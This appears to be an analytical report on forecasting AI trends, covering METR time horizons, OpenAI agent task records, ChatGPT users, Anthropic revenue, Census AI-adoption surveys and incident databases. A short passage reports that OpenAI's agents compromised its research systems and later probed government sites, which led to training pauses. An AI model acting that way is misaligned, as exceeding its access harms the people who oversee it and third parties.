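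Staff estimates of their own productivity are much less reliable. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Even if individuals became 12 times as fast, the company as a whole would not. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model is human work and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish. If people work 12 times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, the whole process takes 54% as long, which makes it only 1.85 times as fast.

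OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer in OpenAI's November report was 40% of their team's headcount or, as a separate choice, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, people who would give up 40% of it must think that agents make each remaining person at least 1.7 times as productive. That is well below 12, although it also comes from a survey, and from a different company.

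Controlled trials should be more reliable, but the spread of AI has begun to distort them too. METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers by about 20% in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more developers refused to join the second trial because they would not do some of their work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to work without it, so the trial lost the people who would have shown the largest effect. Lower pay also changed who took part.

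METR's researchers disagree about how to interpret such evidence. Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion, and colleagues at METR reject it. The assumption about conciseness is doubtful because AI can easily produce long code.

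According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, but left open how much of the gain came from AI. Their explanation is partly compatible with METR's, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Spending more on AI agents is both a budget increase and a form of AI assistance, so the two explanations overlap.

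The difference matters to forecasters mainly because growth from each cause would slow for different reasons. Growth that depends on larger budgets slows when investors stop increasing them. AI assistance could sustain growth or even speed it up, because better models help produce still better ones, unless another part of research becomes a bottleneck. METR saw no such bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

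In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes a steep acceleration in 2026 in the company's progress in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. He attributes it mostly to larger investments in long-term research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. He measures progress by log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. He gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. His statement covers only pretraining at one company, so both he and METR may be right.

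Perplexity would also have been a poor guide to recent progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Extrapolating it would have suggested stagnation, but METR's time horizons were doubling quickly over most of that time because developers were improving models after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artefact.

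### Why the public index looks steadier

Epoch AI's index of public models shows much less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. According to a Russian report on OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times Epoch's rate.

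Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* dates an earlier acceleration in the public index to early 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and also found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four capability measures. So the dispute is about whether a second acceleration began in late 2025.

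The difference may be because Anthropic was catching up. If the best models improve by 14 points a year and a company starts the year 10 points behind, it has to gain 24 points to draw level by the end. That is 1.7 times the leaders' pace, but catching up can't sustain it once the gap closes. Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits his view, since one company catching up affects a combined trend less.

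The public index also excludes unreleased models. If companies wait longer before releasing their best models, or never release them, public scores can rise steadily while internal progress speeds up. As with reporting delays in an epidemic, a constant release delay doesn't change the measured growth rate, but a lengthening delay makes growth look slower than it is.

### What the training pauses did

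Developers can also slow a trend deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so on 12 September, in the middle of METR's study. Pachocki had made a similar appeal a few days earlier, according to Fortune (2026), and later proposed that companies agree on a level of perplexity they would not go beyond until they had better ways to monitor AI behaviour. If companies adopted such a limit, the trend would stop there, however well it had fitted past data.

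OpenAI's pauses are the best-documented case so far. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and the computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply.

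On 7 August OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its new model, Astra, because of early signs that it might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's September report shows that in the following week, the number of graphics processors (the chips used for training) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

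So the August restrictions mostly moved computing power from one group of models to others. This probably slowed Astra, because training an older model is not a perfect substitute for training the newest one. But researchers may have learned things from the other models that they could later apply to Astra. OpenAI did not estimate how much capability it lost or how long the delay lasted.

Such an effect would probably be hard to see. If a two-week pause stopped all progress and growth then resumed at the old rate, every later value would arrive two weeks late. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon on any given date would be about 8% lower than without the pause. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model is many times larger than that. An index rising by 14 points a year would be about half a point lower. Even a complete stop of three months would lower the horizon by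 only about 44%, which is less than the change that METR's choice of scoring rule made to the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A pause of this kind delays growth but does not lengthen the doubling time afterwards unless it has lasting effects, such as stricter controls that slow every later experiment or researchers moving to other work. OpenAI reports that some researchers have moved. The working time its staff recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through both new hires and transfers from other research, and grew faster after the July incident.

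OpenAI paused training again in late September (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The effect of these decisions on progress is harder to judge, because OpenAI's figures on chips end before them. Development continued in some form, since OpenAI's later graph of perplexity includes GPT-6.2 and a still better internal model. Shelving GPT-6.1 kept it out of public use and therefore out of public indices, but there is no sign that OpenAI lost what it had learned in building it.

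### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

The second set of evidence concerns work that OpenAI's researchers actually gave to AI agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed for it. In its September report it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November report gives these rates of success without human help:

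| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks can't keep doubling every seven months, because it can't exceed 100%, so the odds of success are a better measure. They rose from 0.30 to 0.85 (nearly threefold) for tasks of two to four hours, and from 0.15 to 0.54 (about 3.6-fold) for tasks of four to eight hours.

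Agents' success varies greatly with the type of work. Their success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

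For this reason, OpenAI warns that its success rates depend on more than model quality. As agents improve, researchers may give them different tasks. In a hypothetical example, researchers assign 100 tasks in March and 100 in October.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) | 40 of 50 succeed (80%) |
| Difficult code | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) | 10 of 50 succeed (20%) |
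| All tasks | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) |

Agents have become better at both types of task, but their average success rate has not changed because researchers now trust them with more of the difficult code. If the mix had stayed as it was in March, the October average would have been 68%. The average can also rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and assign mostly those. A fair comparison needs success rates for each type of task in both months, combined with the same weights.

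OpenAI's figures hold task length roughly constant, which removes one source of this problem but not the others. Its September report describes changes that could bias the trend in either direction. Between January and August, researchers gave agents longer and more high-level work, which would tend to lower the average. They also greatly increased their use of agents for technical questions and monitoring, where success rates are high. Without a monthly breakdown, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger.

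Researchers' spending on agents has grown much faster than the agents' success. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, doubling about once a month. But spending is an input, like the network capacity that WorldCom mistook for traffic, and researchers may run many agents at once because each one often fails.

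### Does the benchmark overstate real work 33-fold?

Naam uses this record, and similar data from Google, to argue that forecasts based on METR's benchmark are badly wrong about real research. He puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from index scores are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. By his calculation, the forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known account of rapid AI progress, is more than 100 times too high.

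Part of the gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR times skilled programmers who are usually new to the task, while a specialist who knows the field and the code can be much faster. Naam mentions an estimate of up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier bases its times on such a specialist and the full factor applies, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. The true factor is unknown and probably varies from task to task.

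The 9-hour figure is also an extrapolation. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview is an older model from a different company, but it suggests that the rule for converting index points into hours may contribute to the gap.

Another problem is that some tasks in real work are unclear or impossible. A researcher may forget to mention a requirement, or a tool the agent needs may be broken. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and thinks the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusion. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks, because if 20% of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80%, however short the tasks are.

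Smaller changes matter too. Suppose the odds of success on feasible tasks halve each time task length doubles, and an agent's 50% horizon on these tasks rises from 2 hours to 4. Suppose also that researchers give more careless instructions over the same period, so the share of impossible tasks rises from 10% to 15%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on feasible tasks | 2 hours | 4 hours |
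| Impossible tasks | 10% | 15% |
| Success on all 4-hour tasks | 30% | 42.5% |
| 50% horizon on all tasks | 1.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 80% horizon on all tasks | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent first has to succeed at 89% of the feasible ones (0.8 / 0.9), and afterwards at 94%. The required odds of success double from 8:1 to 16:1, which cancels the doubling in ability. The 80% horizon therefore has not moved, even though agents have become much more useful for long tasks.

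OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. If we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The doubling time is therefore about 5 months for the 50% horizon and about 19 months for the 80% horizon. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% horizon is far below both task lengths. The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since he used more data and adjusted it.

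The same thing can happen on a benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but that its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Its odds of success fell more slowly as tasks got longer than those of earlier models had. Progress was therefore much greater on long tasks than on short ones.

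Using an 80% threshold makes Naam's gap look larger. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about four times the 80% horizon, so an extrapolated 80% horizon of 9 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 35 hours. That is 16 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data, about half the gap at 80%. The right threshold depends on whether the user can check the work. A researcher who can check an agent's work quickly may be satisfied with 50%, while someone who must rely on it unchecked would need much more than 80%.

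Naam is right that a laboratory should plan around its own success rates. His claim that the gap is widening matters more for doubling times, because a constant gap would leave them unchanged. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives nearly fourfold growth from March to October. By the rough calculation above, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and its 80% horizon 1.3-fold. The gap therefore widened by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% threshold and 3 at the 80% threshold, unless the change in the mix of tasks explains the difference. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

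## Users, revenue and business adoption of AI

OpenAI's task records describe work inside one company. The wider spread of AI is easier to track because companies announce their user numbers, investors ask about revenue, and the US government surveys businesses about their use of AI. Extrapolation greatly overestimated the growth of ChatGPT's users in 2026 and underestimated the growth of Anthropic's revenue. In the government survey, a new question caused a jump in reported AI use that could be mistaken for a sudden rise in adoption.

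### ChatGPT's weekly users

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 800 million in early October, according to the list of OpenAI's announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). That is a doubling time of about 9 months. At the same pace, it would have had nearly 2 billion weekly users by late September 2026. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion at that time, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

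OpenAI seems to have expected the trend to continue too. According to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, the company had planned to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, almost exactly what a 9-month doubling time implies. ChatGPT passed that number about eight months late, in August 2026. US media blamed growing competition, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

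The doubling time had changed several times before and after the forecast:

| Period | Weekly users | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 million | about 9 months |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 million | about 6 months |
| End of March to October 2025 | 500 to 800 million | about 9 months |
| October 2025 to August 2026 | 800 million to 1 billion | about 32 months |
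| August to late September 2026 | 1 to 1.2 billion | 4 to 8 months |

The last row is uncertain because OpenAI announces round numbers and doesn't give the day ChatGPT reached them. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI manager Adam Fry describes a gain of 200 million users in two months, which gives the 8-month doubling time. Growth probably slowed after that, because at the same pace ChatGPT would have had about 1.45 billion weekly users by 2 December, when OpenAI still described the total as more than 1.2 billion.

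OpenAI also switched between weekly and monthly user counts. In June 2026 it announced 1 billion monthly users, as Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) notes, and it later went back to weekly figures. A monthly count includes people who open ChatGPT only once or twice a month, so adding the June number to the weekly series would date the rise to 1 billion weekly users two months too early.

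### How saturation lengthens a doubling time

ChatGPT's growth had to slow at some point. At its 2025 pace, it would have had more weekly users than the world has people by the spring of 2028. The standard model of growth towards such a limit is the logistic equation,

y′ = r · y · (1 − y/K),

where y is the number of users, y′ the number of new users per unit of time, r the growth rate when hardly anyone uses the product yet, and K the ceiling. The solution is the S-shaped curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K), so the doubling time is

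T = T0 / (1 − y/K),

where T0 is the doubling time at the very start. If T0 is 6 months, the doubling time is 12 months at half the ceiling, 30 months at 80% of it and 60 months at 90%. It changes slowly at first and then very quickly, so a forecaster who relies on recent growth gets little warning.

The ceiling for ChatGPT is the number of people who are online, can get access to it, have a reason to use it at least once a week and don't prefer a competitor. The last two conditions can change within months. Fry says people first used ChatGPT mostly for writing and coding, and over the past year began to look up people, places and products and to ask about money and health. Each new use raises the ceiling by giving more people a reason to come back every week, while better competitors lower it.

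A forecast of saturation would also have been wrong. A logistic curve fitted to ChatGPT's user counts for February 2025, July 2025 and February 2026 levels off at about 1 billion, which ChatGPT exceeded within about seven months. A 9-month doubling time would have taken it from 900 million users in February 2026 to about 1.5 billion in late September, so the exponential forecast was roughly as far above the actual count as the logistic forecast was below it. A logistic curve fitted to the counts for October 2024, October 2025 and late September 2026 levels off at 1.3 billion, but there is little reason to trust this estimate more than the earlier one.

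Sales can keep growing even as the number of users saturates. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying users in total in December. Paying users were thus doubling about once a year, while weekly users were doubling about every 22 months. The December total includes business users, so comparing it with the 50 million consumer subscribers alone would give a misleadingly short doubling time of 9 months.

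### Anthropic's revenue

Most early figures for Anthropic's sales are run rates, which scale revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives $9 billion for the end of 2025 and $47 billion for late May 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives the latest figure in the table.

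| Period | Run rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Start to end of 2025 | about $1 billion to $9 billion | 3.8 months |
| End of 2025 to late May 2026 | $9 billion to $47 billion | 2.1 months |
| Late May to end of July 2026 | $47 billion to over $65 billion | about 4.5 months |

Anthropic's own forecast was much too low. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* summarises a Reuters report that in October 2025 the company's base case for 2026 was a run rate of $20 billion and its target was $26 billion. Continuing the 2025 trend would have given about $32 billion by the end of July, which was half the actual figure but closer to it than either the base case or the target.

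The surge also affected how much computing power Anthropic had available. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. Tenfold growth is one doubling every 3.6 months, and 80-fold growth is one every 1.9 months. The 80-fold figure assumes that the first quarter's growth, roughly a tripling, would repeat for four quarters, so a single unusual quarter can make an annualised rate very large.

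Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its prospectus contains revenue for complete periods, including annual accounts, which US rules require auditors to check. These figures are better evidence than run rates from the press. The quarterly figures below come from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Axios. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full-year total minus the total for the first nine months.

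| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the quarter before | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | 5.3 months |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 2.5 months |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 2.3 months |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 5.4 months |

The press figures were about right, since four times the revenue for the second quarter of 2026 is $46 billion, close to the run rate reported for May. Amodei's 80-fold figure looks high, because growth of 132% a quarter comes to about 29-fold a year. The two growth figures can still be consistent, because a quarter's revenue reflects average sales over three months, which are lower than sales at the end of the quarter when sales are rising fast.

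Forecasts based on a single quarter's growth would have been too low at one point and too high at another. Repeating the 48% growth of late 2025 gives $3.0 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which is about a third too low. Repeating the second quarter's 144% growth gives $28 billion for the third quarter, which is two-thirds too high.

Over whole years, however, the growth rate was fairly steady. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4,585 million for 2025. Revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025, which correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 3.4 months. Another 11.9-fold increase would bring 2026 revenue to about $54 billion. To reach that, Anthropic needs about $21 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. A simple extrapolation from annual revenue will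 therefore probably be nearly right.

Annual growth rates are slow to reflect a slowdown. Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, 13 times that of the year before. Another 13-fold increase would mean about $460 billion for the next 12 months. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* starts from the latest quarter and calculates that revenue over those next 12 months would be about $200 billion if it grew steadily by 47% a quarter, though it predicts that growth will slow further. Both calculations use correct figures from the same accounts, but the first result is more than twice the second.

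Shareholders talked of a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic in mid-August, but expectations fell to around $1.3 trillion after growth slowed in the latest quarter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The drop could affect later growth, because Anthropic needs investors' money to pay for computing power.

Two of the known causes explain only a little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. Anthropic also cut off customers in August for breaking its rules. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, puts their share of revenue between January and September at 5 to 7%.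 Even if those customers would have added 10% to third-quarter revenue, which is a generous guess, growth without either cause would have been about 67%, still less than half the earlier 144%.

### A survey question that nearly doubled adoption

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services". According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose at once to 17–18%. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

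| Series | Share of firms using AI | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Old question, September 2023 to autumn 2025 | 3.7% to 10% | about 17 months |
| Broader question, November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | about 21 months |
| Both joined, autumn 2025 to October 2026 | 10% to 24.6% | about 9 months |

Joining the two series makes adoption appear to double twice as fast as it does under either question alone. About 60% of the apparent growth, measured in doublings, comes from the new wording. The CDC's adoption of a wider definition of AIDS in 1993 had a similar effect.

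The Census Bureau's broader question is probably better than the old one. Ramp, a business payments company, argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that a software firm might not think of itself as producing goods or services, and that the old wording left out AI used in finance, sales and customer service. But the new question can't be used to measure growth until the Bureau has asked it several times.

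Taken separately, the two series suggest steady growth. Poleg finds in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that the share measured by the old question began rising faster around August 2024, going from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year, though he calls the date exploratory. On the broader question, the share has risen by about 8 points a year. If the new wording always multiplies the measured share by about 1.7, as it did in November 2025, then 4.4 points on the old question correspond to about 7.6 on the new one. Adoption thus seems to have continued at nearly the same pace, with no sudden jump.

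Short-term movements in this survey have also misled people into thinking that adoption was falling. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use among the largest companies (at least 250 employees) appeared to have fallen from about 14% to 12% in two months. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that, on the broader question, the share for these companies rose from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. The old series ended too soon for a strict test of whether the decline lasted, but a lasting decline now looks very unlikely.

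The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order by President Trump. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this used to be called AI. In the first results, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the uncertainty, but for now forecasters shouldn't interpret the small fall in "yes" answers as a decline in use.

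Other surveys give very different levels of adoption. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Yet the executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week across the survey. A firm counts as an adopter whether one employee asks a chatbot for help with letters or hundreds of agents write its software.

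### Why users, tokens and revenue grow at different rates

Developers charge many business customers by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model processes. For these sales,

revenue = customers × tokens per customer × price per token.

As with incident reports, the growth rates of the factors add up on a logarithmic scale. If prices fall quickly, usage can double several times while revenue hardly changes.

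Something close to this happened in October 2026 among the 85,000 US companies whose payments Ramp tracks. Inc. Russia reports that their spending on AI rose by 1.65% over the month, while the average price of a million tokens fell by 21%. If all the spending was on tokens, usage rose by about 29% (1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.29). At that pace, usage would double in less than three months and spending in three and a half years. The share of companies paying for AI rose by one percentage point to 56.8%. That share can't double, because it is already above 50%, although its growth rate implies a doubling time of more than three years.

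A single month is weak evidence, and some of this spending is on fixed-price subscriptions. The average price per token also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no developer changes its prices. Ramp's data suggest this is happening, since customer support, where companies often choose cheap models, rose from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October.

The price of using AI models has been falling quickly for a long time. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in late 2026, so the price halved about every four months. Lower prices make more tasks worth giving to a model, but revenue grows only if usage rises enough to more than offset the price cut. After a 90% cut, customers would have to use ten times as many tokens for revenue to stay the same.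 Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks usage would rise that much if it keeps growing as it has. At October's pace, a tenfold increase would take about nine months.

A company's share of tokens can also be a poor guide to its share of spending. On Vercel's platform, which passes developers' requests to various models, open models (which anyone can download and modify) processed 13% of tokens in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

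Most of Anthropic's revenue growth came from heavier use by existing customers. By September 2026, customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, while total revenue had grown 13-fold. If Anthropic calculates both figures on the same basis, these customers account for roughly 70% of its revenue. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, estimates that about 1% of the companies in his data provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from such companies. If a few hundred companies used fewer or cheaper agents, revenue growth could therefore slow while the number of users kept rising.

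User counts are a poor guide to revenue, as OpenAI and Anthropic show. In December 2026, OpenAI had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, 100 million of them paying, and Mediasat puts its revenue at $10 billion a quarter. Anthropic had about 40 million customers and quarterly revenue of $17 billion. That is roughly $100 per paying user at OpenAI and $425 per customer at Anthropic, although the companies may count customers differently. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) recalls, Amodei said it was perhaps the most likely outcome that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, a prediction that user numbers alone would not have supported.

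The difference in accounting makes Anthropic's lead look somewhat larger than it is. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Futurum Group notes that Anthropic's accounting method gives higher totals than the method used by companies that subtract their partners' share. The choice of method affects the doubling time only if the share of sales made through partners changes.

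The right measure to extrapolate depends on what the forecast is for. Investors need forecasts of revenue, and data-centre builders need forecasts of token use. For incident rates, the number of agent runs may be the best measure of exposure.

### When computing power runs short

AI companies can sell only as much as their computers can process, and chips, buildings and power connections take a long time to obtain. Revenue can also grow because a company earns more per dollar it spends on computing. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on computing and infrastructure as in the same period of 2025 and earned about 3 times as much revenue per dollar of that spending, so its revenue grew 13-fold.

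Revenue per dollar of computing can rise because models and chips become more efficient or because customers pay more for better answers. Anthropic's rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Grandhi. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that the company's computing costs reached $10 billion in the third quarter, which means revenue per dollar fell to about $1.70. Half of the $10 billion went on capacity bought through short-term deals, at much higher prices than under Anthropic's long-term contracts.

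A company that pays extra for capacity at short notice probably doesn't have enough of it, so part of the slowdown in the third quarter may reflect a shortage of supply, with demand still growing faster than sales. But Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20% in September, and a company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to charge them less. The accounts don't show whether short supply or slower growth in demand contributed more to the slowdown.

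Anthropic also has some room to shift computing power from research to customers. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers. But shifting more computing power to customers would slow the development of new models, and models less than six months old brought in over 80% of revenue in the third quarter. A long pause in releases could therefore reduce revenue growth within a few months, even if it barely changed the trend in capability.

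To avoid further shortages, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure and some of it as late as 2045. It owes much of this money regardless of its sales. The builders of fibre-optic networks made a similar bet on Internet traffic. Unlike them, Anthropic already had customers using more than it had planned for, but many of these customers have no long-term contract and can leave when a cheaper model is good enough.

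## Counts of AI incidents in public databases

Incident counts are supposed to show how often AI use goes wrong. The main public databases take their incidents mostly from the news. In the best known, the yearly count has been doubling about every year and a half. AI use, as measured by users and revenue, has grown much faster. This could mean that AI is causing less harm per use, or that a growing share of the harm never reaches the databases.

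### How an event becomes a recorded incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the safety researcher Sean McGregor began building in 2018. Most submissions are news articles, and human editors group articles about the same event into one incident. An incident is any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents.

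The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. An entry doesn't require proof. In one case, the system classified as an incident a claim that an AI model had replaced most of a company's software developers, while labelling the information unverified and anonymous.

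The OECD's monitor can also count one event several times. It processes articles in a rolling window of four days, so a lawsuit or follow-up article that appears later may create a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. AIID has fewer duplicates, but a single AIID incident can cover hundreds of cases of harm.

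### What the counts show

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the field, gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. That is a rise of 55%, or a doubling time of about 19 months. The OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 in early 2026, more than AIID recorded in all of 2025. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, AIID contained 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's page later showed about 19,000 incidents and hazards.

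The number of incidents AIID has added is the best available guide for 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports over sixty new incidents for June and July 2025. The rest of the table comes from the next four editions, which cover August to October, November to January, February to April and May to July.

| Period | Incidents added | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | over 60 | about 30 |
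| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |

The monthly rate rose by about 60% over the whole period, a doubling time of roughly 16 months, but most of the rise came in the last three months. The data from August to April alone give a doubling time of about four and a half years, while the last two rows alone give about seven months.

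The table shows when AIID added incidents, which can be years after they happened. In early 2026, Atherton searched news outlets in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for events the database had missed, and found several fake medical advertisements from 2024. Of the first 25 incidents in the batch for February to April, 9 had happened before 2026, including 2 in 2024.

Late additions like these raise the totals for past years. Growth can then look slower than it is if a forecaster compares an older year that editors have had time to complete with a recent one that they haven't. If later searches added 20% to the 233 incidents of 2024, and nobody had yet searched as thoroughly for those of 2025, growth would appear to be 29% instead of 55%, and the apparent doubling time would rise from 19 months to 32. Comparing counts made equally soon after the end of each year is safer.

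### The filters between harm and record

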